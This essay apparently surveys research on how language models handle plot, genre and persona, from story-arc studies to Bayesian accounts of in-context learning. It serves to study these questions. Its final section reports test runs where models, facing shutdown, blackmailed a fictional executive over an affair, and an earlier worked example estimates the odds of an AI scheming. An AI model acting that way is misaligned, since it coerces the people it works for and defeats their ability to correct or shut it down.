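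Another result suggests that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's answers changed little between phases. When Song and colleagues shuffled or reversed the order of its answers, its score for following the character's development fell by only 1 to 6 points, compared with 9 to 23 points for a model trained on their data. A model can therefore portray a recognizable Harry without making it clear whether he is the Harry of the first book or the fifth. Training reduces this problem, so it doesn't seem to be a fixed limit of language models.

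### Slow and sudden changes of persona

How these results apply to personas depends on how a story might change them. Suppose an assistant betrays its user at turn 200 after an insult at turn 12 and a broken promise at turn 90. For the plot to explain this, the model has to connect the two events, remember their order and recognize that the story has reached the point where a betrayal would fit. This is similar to the whole-book claims in NoCha and the phases in ARCANE, both of which have been difficult for models.

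A few local cues could have a similar effect even if the model can't follow the whole plot. If a user writes that the machine has finally found the switch for its own alarm, that one sentence may make a villain's reply more likely, whatever happened in the previous 199 turns. The phase labels in ARCANE show that a few words can change how a model plays a character, though those models were told to play one and did not drift into it. Poor comprehension of long plots is therefore evidence against slow, carefully timed betrayals, but hardly any evidence against sudden ones.

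## What shapes do the stories that models write take?

If a model predicts that stories of a certain kind will end in betrayal, it should also write betrayals when asked for such a story. Reading tests can't show whether it does, so researchers have also compared stories written by models with stories written by people. Many of these comparisons use story arcs, which can follow a text's emotional tone as well as a protagonist's fortune.

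### How to compute an emotional arc

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut drew stories as curves, with time on one axis and fortune on the other, and thought that computers could handle such simple shapes. Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, tried this on 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. They computed each arc like this:

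1. Take the first 10,000 words of the book.
2. Look the words up in a list of happiness ratings and average the ratings.
3. Move the 10,000-word window forward a little and repeat until it reaches the end.
4. Plot the averages in order.

Word ratings are very unreliable for single sentences, so the window has to be large, which makes the arc miss brief moments. In the Harry Potter books, it shows the major highs and lows but not Harry and Ginny's first kiss. Reagan and colleagues also stress that an arc is not a plot, since very different events can produce the same fall in mood.

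To find the most common shapes, they used singular value decomposition, a technique from linear algebra. It finds a small set of curves that reproduce all the arcs as closely as possible when added together in different amounts:

```
arc of a book ≈ its average score + a × curve 1 + b × curve 2 + c × curve 3 + ...
```

The amounts a, b and c can be negative, which turns a curve upside down. The first three curves therefore give six shapes:

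| Curve | Right way up | Upside down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rise ("rags to riches") | Fall ("riches to rags") |
| 2 | Fall, rise ("man in a hole") | Rise, fall ("Icarus") |
| 3 | Rise, fall, rise ("Cinderella") | Fall, rise, fall ("Oedipus") |

Reagan and colleagues report that two other methods of grouping the arcs supported the same six shapes, although one of them, a type of neural network, found only five.

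### Does smoothing create the shapes?

Simple counting also gives six shapes. A curve that changes direction at most twice can start by rising or falling and then turn zero, one or two times. Any collection of smooth enough curves will fit these labels, and the method produces very smooth curves because its windows overlap heavily. If it scores a 50,000-word book at 200 points, each window starts about 200 words after the previous one and shares 98 percent of its words with it.

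An earlier attempt by the literary scholar Matthew Jockers had a more obvious problem. He smoothed arcs with a Fourier transform, which builds a curve out of repeating waves. Schmidt (2015), in *Commodius vici of recirculation*, pointed out that this forces an arc to end at the same level where it began. When he gave Jockers's software an artificial plot that climbed steadily from −5 to 5, it came out wavy. Jockers conceded that a better method was probably needed.

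Reagan and colleagues used a moving average, which avoids that mistake. But Enderle, in *A Plot of Brownian Noise*, got almost identical curves from 2,000 random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. If you toss a coin 200 times and move up for heads and down for tails, your path will usually have a few long rises and falls too. Unrelated random numbers also produced the curves after very heavy smoothing. With a window a fifth as long as the series, roughly the proportion for a 50,000-word book, the first six curves matched but the next six did not. Smoothing alone therefore probably doesn't fully explain the curves, but a mood that drifts at random would be enough to produce them.

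Reagan and colleagues compared the books with copies whose words they had shuffled. This test is too easy to pass, because shuffling also removes the tendency of each paragraph to resemble the one before. Schmidt argued in *plot arceology emotion and tension* that they should at least have compared the books with a random walk. The six shapes are therefore weak evidence that authors draw on six basic plots. They still work as labels, and two groups of stories can differ in how often each one applies.

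### GPT-4's happy endings

Tian and colleagues used arc labels to compare their film synopses with counterparts written by GPT-4. Annotators read each synopsis and judged the protagonist's fortune directly, so smoothing could not have created the shapes. The researchers also added a seventh arc, in which the protagonist falls into trouble and recovers twice.

| Arc | Protagonist's fortune | Films | GPT-4 |
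|---|---|---|---|
| Man in a hole | Fall, rise | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| Double man in a hole | Fall, rise, fall, rise | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, rise | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Riches to rags | Fall | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | Fall, rise, fall | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Icarus | Rise, fall | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| Rags to riches | Rise | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The three arcs that end in a fall account for 28.8 percent of the films but only 5.9 percent of GPT-4's synopses. GPT-4 placed the first three turning points about where the films had them, but put the major setback and the climax much earlier. Its protagonists felt calmer and happier than those of the films, especially in the second half. This tendency to settle conflicts early and happily is called resolution bias.

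In one experiment, a model wrote more suspenseful stories when the outline marked the turning points. It wrote the first version from a plain outline. For the second, it first marked the point of no return, the major setback and the climax in the outline. The third used setbacks and climaxes by human writers. Readers ranked the plain version most suspenseful 8 percent of the time, the version with the model's own turning points 48 percent and the one with human turning points 46 percent. The human events were often more intriguing, but they sometimes made the rest of the plot illogical.

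Naming an arc in the prompt also made a set of stories more varied. Readers judged the stories with assigned arcs more diverse overall in 68 percent of comparisons, and those without in 23 percent. But GPT-4 produced the requested arc only 54 percent of the time. It succeeded 67 percent of the time with Icarus and 64 percent with Oedipus, which both end badly, although Tian and colleagues conclude that it struggles with negative plots. It did worst on a steady fall and on Cinderella, at 33 percent each.

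In one of the stories with an assigned arc, a woman in white seems to be guiding Tom out of a burning manor, but she is leading him to his death. This twist is a recognisable trope, and it shows that the model could write treachery when the prompt called for an arc suited to treachery.

### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025) built a much larger collection for *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* by having OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. The prompt, "Write a 1500 word potential American story", specified little beyond length and nationality, and the nationality changed for each country.

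In the typical American story, a woman leaves a stressful job in the city and returns to her small hometown. She learns that a developer wants to demolish the old buildings, or that people have lost touch with their history. She organizes a festival, the town revives and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian version, a guardian spirit in the forest warns her that people and nature are out of balance, and she often solves this by organizing the village too. In a Ghanaian version, the young people are absorbed in their smartphones until the heroine teaches them traditional dances.

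The titles are just as repetitive. Of the 50 American stories, 23 have titles that begin with "The Last Train", and 20 of the 50 Norwegian stories are called "The Whispering Pines". Rettberg and Wigers note that the plot of the Norwegian stories is hardly Norwegian. In the best-known Norwegian folktales, a boy called Askeladden leaves his family and never thinks of going home. He outwits his opponents and wins a princess and half the kingdom.

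Even stories about war follow the pattern. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force villagers into a refugee camp. The villagers paint murals, the world takes notice, and a peace agreement lets them return. But another Palestinian story ends with the struggle unresolved, and in some Indian ones the heroine's goal is to leave her village for an education. Rettberg and Wigers read the stories from four countries closely and only sampled the rest, so nobody has counted how many of the 11,800 fit the pattern.

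### Friendly characters and finished stories

Relationships in model-written stories also tend to be friendly. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared about 1,000 science fiction stories by four models with 168 human ones. They divided each story into about a hundred pieces and used a classifier to label the tone of each piece as positive or negative. Two characters who appeared in the same piece had a tie, which counted as +1 or −1 depending on the overall tone of the pieces they shared. The average tie can be converted into the share of ties that were positive:

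```
share of positive ties = (1 + average tie) / 2
```

| Writer | Average tie | Share positive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.659 | 83% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.374 | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.312 | 66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.235 | 62% |
| People | −0.061 | 47% |

The method measures the mood of scenes more than the relationships between characters, so two close friends who spend the story running from a monster would probably have a negative tie. Also, the human stories came from Project Gutenberg, whose texts are mostly old, so some of the gap may reflect how science fiction has changed.

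In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took 200 more recent human stories from a Reddit forum, had a model turn each one into a writing prompt, and collected 4,400 stories from eight models. A classifier then sorted the protagonists by eight pairs of opposite traits, such as complex or simple. They report that the typical protagonists of human and model stories differed on only one pair. The model's protagonist had closure, meaning that the ending settled all questions about them, while the human writer's was left open. Results were similar for models with at least 14 billion parameters and smaller ones.

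Part of this difference could come from the instructions, which asked the models, but not the people on Reddit, for a "complete" short story. Still, only 59 percent of the protagonists in the models' science fiction and fantasy had closure. When models wrote several stories from the same prompt, usually some of the stories gave the character closure and others didn't.

### Where the default plot is a battle

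Models don't always default to a return to a peaceful village. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese web fiction, a genre of very long serialized novels whose heroes often gain extraordinary powers. They adapted Propp's list into 34 functions, including one for the "golden finger", a gift or ability that gives the hero an unfair advantage. They then had three models continue the same opening five times each. In the opening, a man called Su Ye hides from a masked stranger and suddenly loses his memory.

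All five of DeepSeek-R1's continuations went on to the outcome of a battle. Doubao's five each had seven functions, which were the same and in the same order except for the fourth, and ended with the hero meeting a giver, responding and gaining a power. Ma and colleagues summarize the usual pattern as a hero who sets out, conquers the enemy and triumphs. Although their characters don't organize festivals, these stories are as formulaic as gpt-4o-mini's.

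Ma and colleagues blame the repetition on models' failure to understand narrative functions, but their results don't support this well. Doubao and Qwen3-32b both identified functions with 36 percent accuracy, yet Qwen's five continuations all had different sequences. The experiment also used only one opening and had no human continuations for comparison.

### Newer models

Stories by newer models still tend to resolve early. In the 100-Endings tests, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, the models' endings were easier to predict than those of stories in *The New Yorker*.

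Some models' story plans are much more alike than others'. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Landscape*, gave six models a list of 200 possible story features and asked them to choose 20 for a story plan. They repeated this 160 times for each type of instruction. With basic instructions, two of GPT-5's plans shared about nine features on average, while two of Qwen-Max's shared about three. Two random plans would share two on average. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Qwen-Max.

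GPT-5's habits were also easy to redirect. It chose different features when told to be a hopeful writer than when told to be a cynical one, though it was about equally consistent in both roles. *Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of the same six models, found that the models chose features of style 1.78 times as often as features of events. Asking for creativity made them choose events even less often. However, these experiments concern plans, and the stories a model writes may differ from the ones it plans.

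### Why do models write this way?

Resolution bias and sameness may have different causes. The Chinese stories are repetitive but not peaceful, and a model could in principle write many stories that end happily but have nothing else in common.

A model that favors probable text will exaggerate whatever is already common. This could explain why GPT-4 used man in a hole, the most common arc among the films, even more often than the films do. A rough test is to square each arc's share among the films, which favors the common ones, and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. Man in a hole then rises from 31 to 48 percent, close to GPT-4's 51. But the same calculation gives 11 percent for the steady fall and 1 percent for the steady rise, whereas GPT-4's figures were 1.3 and 13, so something else also pushed it toward happy endings.

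That push could come from the training text, because recent films are only a stand-in for everything GPT-4 learned from. Rettberg and Wigers point to the Hallmark Channel's television films. In a *New York Times* analysis of 424 of them, 40 percent had a heroine who returns to her small hometown. Summaries of such films, and self-published romances with similar plots, are probably in the training data.

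**Post-training for pleasantness.** Developers train assistants to be helpful and harmless, and people who rate answers may prefer cheerful ones. Tian and colleagues suggest this as a possible cause of the happy endings in models' stories. Rettberg and Wigers add that models learn to refuse requests involving harassment, extremism or self-harm, which are central to many novels. Developers also filter violent and sexual material out of the training text, so a base model might have some of the same bias.

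The best test would be to give a base model and its post-trained version the same story openings and compare the endings. None of these studies did this. Tian and colleagues cite *Predicting vs. Acting* (Margaret Li and colleagues, 2024), which found that post-trained models are less diverse than base models, but it didn't examine happy endings. In *The AI-Fiction Paradox* (2026), Elkins recalls that early models she and a colleague had trained further on particular authors wrote in distinctive voices. One of their systems made sexual jokes and invited people to smoke weed. She treats post-training as an untested explanation because those experiments also differed from recent ones in almost everything else, including the models, data and prompts.

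Short length may make models' stories simpler, because 1,500 words leave little room for a second reversal, but it doesn't explain why the stories end happily. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the films and GPT-4's versions were about equally long, yet the films ended badly almost five times as often.

**Bare prompts.** A model asked for 50 American stories in separate chats starts each one from the same few words, without access to the other 49, so it has no way to avoid repeating itself. Fifty people given the same request would each draw on a different life. The experiments with arcs and turning points show that more detailed prompts change the results. Elkins also reports preliminary findings that the same model writes markedly different novels depending on how people use it. But GPT-4 still chose the same arc half the time when it was given a genre and an opening for each film. Elkins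 cites a study by Hernandez Brito in which expert prompts changed the conventions a model used without reliably making its plots seem more diverse.

The most plausible explanation combines these causes. A preference for probable text, made worse by bare prompts, would make the stories similar, and cheerful training data or post-training would make their endings happy. Without a comparison of base and post-trained models, we can't say how much each cause contributes.

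### Reconciliation and the hidden villain

These results pose a problem for trope theories. Suppose a user insults an assistant, and the model treats the conversation as a story. If the model follows the plot it writes most often, the user and the assistant should talk the problem out and part as friends. One of Tian and colleagues' annotators complained that GPT-4's stories resolved conflicts this way, by "talking it out" or some "community effort". A theory that predicts betrayal has to explain why the model would follow a plot that it rarely chooses in its own stories.

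The arcs are weaker evidence against betrayal than they seem, because they follow the protagonist's fortunes. A man-in-a-hole story can include a treacherous servant, as long as the hero recovers. If the user is the hero and the assistant is the servant, the assistant can betray the user midway and the story can still end happily. The friendly relationships in Nonaka and Perry's stories and the mild conflicts in Rettberg and Wigers's are more direct evidence against betrayal, although neither study counted traitors.

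These stories may reveal the taste of the post-trained assistant and not everything the model has learned about plots, as a defender of the theory could also argue. But the assistant is the character users talk to. If post-training makes it write about reconciliation, the same training could make it seek reconciliation in conversation.

The better defense of the theory is that the default depends on the context. DeepSeek-R1 wrote battles after an opening from a genre full of them, and GPT-4 wrote the woman in white when it had an arc to follow. A conversation that strongly resembled a story about a treacherous machine might overcome the usual preference for peace. If so, a long conversation would bring out the villain only if it also contained cues strong enough to make betrayal more likely than reconciliation.

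## Does a model infer what kind of story it is in?

How strong those cues must be depends on how a model infers what kind of text it is given. Genre inference is a model's implicit estimate, from the text so far, of what kind of document or story it is continuing. A text that begins "The server room was dark" could be a thriller or a technician's report about a power cut. These would continue very differently, so a good predictor has to allow for both.

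### Prediction as a mixture of genres

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of how this could work. In-context learning means picking up a task from the prompt, without further training. For example, a prompt might give the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then break off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish", without being told that the task is to name nationalities.

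Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document has a hidden type, such as a short biography, which governs what tends to follow what. A model that can infer the type from the first few sentences will predict the rest better, so training rewards this inference. A prompt then sets off the same inference. With genres as the hidden types, the account looks like this:

```
p(y | x) = sum over genres g of  p(y | g, x) × p(g | x)

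p(g | x) is proportional to  p(x | g) × p(g)
```

Here x is the text so far and y is a possible continuation. p(g | x) is the probability that the text belongs to genre g, and p(y | g, x) is the probability of the continuation if it does. The second line is Bayes' rule, which multiplies how common the genre is, p(g), by how likely this text is in that genre, p(x | g).

Suppose a text consists of messages between a company's AI system and its staff. In this invented example, 5 percent of such texts are thrillers about AI and 95 percent are ordinary office email threads. Three details then appear: it is past midnight, somebody mentions a plan to shut the system down, and an engineer is hiding something. Each detail is five times as likely in a thriller as in an email thread. The AI schemes against people in 60 percent of the thrillers and 1 percent of the email threads.

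| Details so far | Odds of thriller to email | Probability of thriller | Predicted scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 19 | 5% | 4% |
| 1 | 5 : 19 | 21% | 13% |
| 2 | 25 : 19 | 57% | 35% |
| 3 | 125 : 19 | 87% | 52% |
| 4 | 625 : 19 | 97% | 58% |

Although the AI has done nothing suspicious, the predicted chance that it will scheme has risen from 4 to 52 percent. More details of this kind can't raise it above 60 percent, the chance that the AI schemes if the story is certain to be a thriller. Other details can lower it. An expense form that is five times as likely in office email as in a thriller would cancel one of the three cues, so the shift is reversible, unlike the one-way switch in Nardo's argument.

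The calculation assumes that the details are independent within each genre. If midnight, shutdowns and secrets always appeared together, all three would be no more informative than one, and the prediction would not rise above 13 percent.

The 52 percent is also the chance that the AI schemes at some point in the text, which may be later than its next message. Any knowledge of when the treachery comes in a plot would enter through p(y | g, x). Anthropic's hypothesis that a model can treat a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story depends on genre inference, regardless of any knowledge about timing.

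### What the theory proves

Xie and colleagues proved their result for artificial documents generated by a hidden Markov model, which moves through a chain of unseen states and emits a token at each. Each document's type sets the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Xie and colleagues also assumed a perfect predictor of such documents.

A prompt full of examples is unlike most documents, since biographies seldom jump from one person's nationality to another person's name. The proof shows that the predictor still identifies the right type as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the type than the unnatural transitions between examples obscure. Small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial documents learned in context, and the hidden types were essential for this.

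*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) derives upper bounds on a model's prediction error from the number and length of the prompts it trained on. But *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that Xie and colleagues' result was not proved for arbitrary natural-language prompts. Small networks in controlled tasks match exact Bayesian predictions most closely.

Hidden Markov models also represent stories poorly. Each state depends only on the one before it, so a model with a fixed number of states can't keep track of adventures nested arbitrarily deep. Lakoff made the same objection to a device that steps through Propp's functions. The proof therefore gives much more support to the idea that a predictor can infer a text's type than to the idea that it can follow a plot.

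### How many examples make a persona?

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested the account on personas in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model already post-trained as an assistant, and put up to 128 exchanges in its prompt. Each exchange asked whether the assistant would say a certain statement, and the assistant answered yes or no as a particular persona would. The five personas were a psychopath, a narcissist, a manipulative "Machiavellian", a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning.

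The probability of an answer that matched the persona followed an S-shaped curve, changing little over the first examples, then climbing steeply and leveling off. Bayes' rule predicts this shape. If each example multiplies the odds by the same factor, the probability changes slowly near 0 or 100 percent and quickly in between, as in the thriller example.

The later examples had less effect than the earlier ones, however, so Bigelow and colleagues added a discount. They also tested steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activity to push its output toward a concept. Their full formula is:

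```
log odds of the persona = b + γ × N^(1 − α) + a × m
```

N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before any of them, and γ is the strength of the evidence. The parameter α determines how quickly further examples count for less, and if it is 0, every example counts fully. The last term is the effect of steering with strength m. In the Bayesian interpretation, examples are evidence and steering changes the prior.

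To see how the parts interact, take the invented values b = −5, γ = 0.5 and α = 0.5:

| Examples | Probability of the persona | With steering that adds 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 8% |
| 25 | 8% | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | 92% |
| 400 | 99% | 99.9% |

Steering halves the distance to even odds, and because of the discount, this cuts the examples needed from 100 to 25. So after 25 examples without steering, a persona may be much closer to appearing than it looks.

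The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behavior on held-out data, averaged over the five personas. It also predicted the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. But the formula had already been fitted to the same personas, and the held-out data differed only in steering strength, so it had to interpolate between strengths rather than predict how a new persona would behave. It also describes averages over many prompts, and each persona had only one alternative.

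These results concern what models know about characters, since the examples are a list of answers with no plot. The examples also present the persona's words as the assistant's own, which is far stronger evidence of a persona than a midnight setting. In an ordinary conversation, the assistant's earlier replies are mostly helpful, and by the same logic they would be evidence against a villain persona.

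### Looking for the mixture inside the network

A formula that fits a model's behavior may not describe what happens inside it. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the mixture inside the model. In one experiment, they trained small networks on sequences of throws from three loaded dice. Each sequence came from one die, with no label identifying the die.

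For each die they calculated a task vector, the network's average internal activity on that die's sequences minus its average on all sequences. Partway through a sequence, the activity was close to a weighted mixture of the three:

```
activity ≈ overall average
         + w1 × (vector 1) + w2 × (vector 2) + w3 × (vector 3)
         + a part for the latest throw
```

The weights closely followed the exact Bayesian probabilities of the three dice. When Yan and colleagues replaced them with different weights, the network's predictions moved toward those of the new mixture. The mixture formula therefore describes something that these small networks compute and use.

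Yan and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using statements by three of the personas from the same collection. As the number of statements rose from 0 to 128, the weight of the right persona rose from a third to 0.95. The final value is better evidence than the starting value, because three weights that add up to 1 must average a third without any statements. But here they only observed the weights, and they had no exact probabilities for comparison. The method also divides all the weight among the three personas, so it can't show how far the model had moved from its usual assistant persona.

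Two of their other results limit how far this account applies to stories. When the training data contained many more dice, the networks could often handle new ones by tracking the frequencies in the sequence itself, and they did so using a part of their internal activity that was almost separate from the task vectors. A model trained on an enormous variety of text may similarly pick up the pattern of a conversation without assigning it to any genre it knows.

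The mixture also failed for sequences with nested brackets, where every bracket that opens must eventually close. To predict these, the network had to retain the whole history of brackets, which no small set of weights could summarize. Unfinished subplots resemble open brackets, so a few weights probably can't summarize a plot with several threads, though they may be enough for a genre or a persona.

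### Reading the genre sentence by sentence

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave the same Llama model short synthetic stories and, after every sentence, asked it to rate how well a concept applied on a scale from 0 to 10. The concepts were six emotions, six genres and, for comparison, six arbitrary ones. They calculated each rating by averaging the possible answers, weighted by the model's probabilities, so an even split between 6 and 8 gave a rating of 7.

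The ratings followed the stories sensibly. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole, sadness rises when he finds frightened creatures further down, and both reverse when he rescues them.

The researchers then ran the stories through the model again without asking anything, and recorded its internal activity at the end of each sentence. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of that activity, predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.9 points out of 10 for both emotions and genres. So the information behind the ratings was present even when the model was only processing the text. The error for arbitrary concepts was only slightly larger, at 1.1 points, so this result doesn't make genre special.

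To compare the ratings with the internal activity, they made a map of the concepts from each and measured the distances between concepts. The distances on the two maps correlated at 0.92 for emotions, 0.89 for genres and 0.71 for arbitrary concepts. The genre correlation means that genres with similar ratings also tended to have similar internal activity. It doesn't measure how accurately a story's genre can be identified, and it rests on only 15 distances, one for each pair of the six genres.

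Steering the model toward one concept changed its ratings for that concept and often for related ones. Pushing it toward sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Concepts closer together on the map affected each other more, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres.

It is unclear how much of this concerns genre and how much concerns mood. The map of genres ran from positive to negative, with adventure in between, much like the map of emotions. A trope theory depends on a different distinction, between a thriller about an AI and a real exchange with one. The experiment did not test that distinction, because every text in it was plainly a story. The ratings also applied to whole stories, and a tragic rating does not determine which character will fall or who will betray him.

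### Is in-context learning really Bayesian?

Calling a model "Bayesian" can mean that its predictions move in the right direction as evidence comes in, or that it follows the rules of probability exactly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the stricter claim in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, using data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses or results from patients in a drug trial.

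Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients and gives the next one a 60 percent chance of recovery. It then generates results for 25 more patients from its own predictions before predicting the next. Over many such runs, the average prediction should still be 60 percent, because invented patients add no information. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If the average drifts to 70 percent, the invented results have shifted the model's predictions as if they were new evidence.

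Given 50 coin tosses, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 often failed. More models drifted when they generated 100. Nearly all failed with numbers from a bell curve, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented medical records written in words. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. They also suggested that post-training may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on the coins than the largest GPT-3.

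This test is less damaging for stories, because order matters in a plot but not in a series of coin tosses. Even the small networks that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial documents were sensitive to the order of examples in a prompt. Order matters in ordinary text, so a model trained on it may treat the order of coin tosses as if it mattered too.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that models break the exact rules of Bayesian inference, and measure how much higher the models' surprisal per prediction is than that of an exact Bayesian calculation. After 256 examples, the extra surprisal of two Qwen2.5 models was 0.011 to 0.039 bits in tasks with two or four possible outcomes. This is very little compared with the surprisal of a fair coin toss, which is 1 bit. The models' predictions were also closer to the Bayesian ones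 than to the raw frequencies in the examples, especially when there were few examples. In harder tasks that required predicting numbers, the smaller model's extra surprisal was still 0.13 to 0.32 bits after 100 examples.

A low average excess loss is less reassuring for rare events such as betrayal. If an AI betrays its user in 1 conversation in 10,000 and a model predicts 1 in 100, the model overestimates the danger a hundredfold. Yet its average excess loss is only about 0.014 bits, which is within the range that Chlon and colleagues found for simple tasks.

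*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable pretrained models revise their probabilities more consistently with the theorem. Written reasoning seems to bring the biggest improvement. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models play Twenty Questions and identify fictional proteins from test results. Without reasoning, the models' final probability for the right answer was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal player's. With reasoning, they came close to the exact probabilities for the proteins, and one model stayed mostly consistent over ten questions about an animal.

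Larger models are not always better at weighing new evidence against old. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine models the results of 64 coin tosses and then 16 new ones. From how far each model's estimate moved, they calculated how many new tosses its old belief counted for. The answer should always be 64. It ranged from 20 to 53 when the models saw the tosses written out, and from 9 to 151 when they saw only the totals. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. When three of the models first wrote down the counts in their reasoning, the figure was between 58 and 67.

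These experiments support the Bayesian account as a rough description, at least of models that answer without reasoning. Evidence usually moves their predictions in the right direction, but the size of the change depends on how the prompt presents the evidence. If models treat genre cues the way they treat coin tosses, the 52 percent in the thriller example is only a rough estimate. A model that gave the three details the combined weight of a single detail would predict scheming 13 percent of the time.

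### Rating a story is not acting in it

A model can predict one thing when asked about a text and another when continuing it. To compare the two, Li and colleagues asked each model how many heads to expect in the next 100 coin tosses and recorded the probability it gave to heads as the next word. An ideal observer would give the same answer both ways.

In the smaller models, predictions of the next coin toss did not match answers to a question about 100 tosses. When Llama-3.1-8B, the model in both of Bigelow's experiments, continued a written record of 64 tosses, its predictions largely followed the share of heads in the record. A change of 10 percentage points in that share moved its prediction of the next toss by 7.4 points. When a source in the prompt stated the probability of heads, the same change in the stated probability moved the prediction by only 0.1 points. The model's answers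 about 100 tosses instead followed the stated probability and hardly changed with the record. In larger models, the predictions and answers agreed more closely.

The story ratings are answers to questions of this kind. Bigelow and colleagues showed that they could predict the ratings and change them by steering, but they didn't test whether steering also changed how the model continued the story. For a small model, a prompt that announces a thriller might affect the model's answers about genre more than its continuation, while pages that merely read like a thriller might affect the continuation more.

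Continuing a thriller is also different from behaving like a character in one. If a user asks for the next chapter and the assistant writes that the story's AI locks the laboratory doors, the assistant is doing its job as an author. Its persona would have shifted if the assistant itself deceived the user or misused its access to the company's files. Post-training could keep the probability of such conduct, p(y | g, x), very low even when the model's probability that the text is a thriller, p(g | x), is close to 1.

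An experiment could separate the two terms. A model would work on an ordinary office task with thriller details in the surrounding emails, while researchers recorded its genre ratings, its internal activity and what it did with the files. They would then steer the model toward "thriller" without changing the text. They would have to keep steering throughout the task, because Li and colleagues found that 16 new coin tosses largely erased the effect of a one-off push in two small models, though not in a larger one. If the ratings rose but the model did not harm the files, it would have recognized the genre without acting as a character in the story.

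## Does fiction about AI in the training data change how models act?

Anthropic has tested models on an office task surrounded by dramatic emails, but did not measure what genre the models inferred. In its best-known scenario, from 2025, an AI that can read and send email at a fictional company learns from the messages that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the same figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 80 percent for GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and DeepSeek-R1. These rates don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use. According to Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, the researchers deliberately left the AI no ethical way to achieve its goals, and they knew of no such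 case in a real deployment.

A year later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) proposed that Claude had treated the prompt as the beginning of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned before post-training, most likely from science fiction, about how AIs behave in such situations. In terms of genre inference, the model would have given a high probability to a drama, and AIs facing shutdown often fight back in the dramas it had learned from.

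### Why did Claude blackmail people?

Kutasov and colleagues started with three possible causes of the behavior. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have rewarded it by accident. Training for other skills, such as coding, might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, leaving Claude to act on what it had learned from its original training text.

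Anthropic's researchers think the gap in safety training was largely responsible. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools, whereas in the blackmail test it acts on its own and sends emails. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter version for general readers, adds that a scaled-down version of the safety training only slightly reduced misbehavior in a small Claude model, and that the improvement soon stopped.

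Misbehavior fell when researchers put several versions of a small model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scores well. This is evidence that safety training had not been rewarding blackmail, since more of it should then have increased misbehavior. It is weaker evidence against a side effect of other training, because the experiment used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness. Base models with only light chat training also blackmailed people in more than 60 percent of runs, which suggests that the behavior came from the text they were first trained on. However, the chats used for that light training came from one of Anthropic's full training runs, so they could have passed on habits that a model had learned there.

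Another experiment, which used no fiction, is also consistent with a gap in safety training. The researchers took ordinary safety chats and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. With these additions, misbehavior in the tests fell faster during training. Claude may simply have failed to apply what it had learned in chats to a prompt in an unfamiliar format.

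The main evidence for the story explanation comes from changing the AI's name. In a scenario where the AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that another name partly detaches the model from the character that safety training shaped. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, answers differently when asked what "Claude" believes than when asked what "you" believe.

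This interpretation seems right, but the events in the scenario were the same under every name. The experiment shows that the character the model plays matters, but it doesn't show where that character's habits came from. They could come from science fiction, but also from news reports, essays about the dangers of AI, or accounts of how people behave when they are about to lose their jobs.

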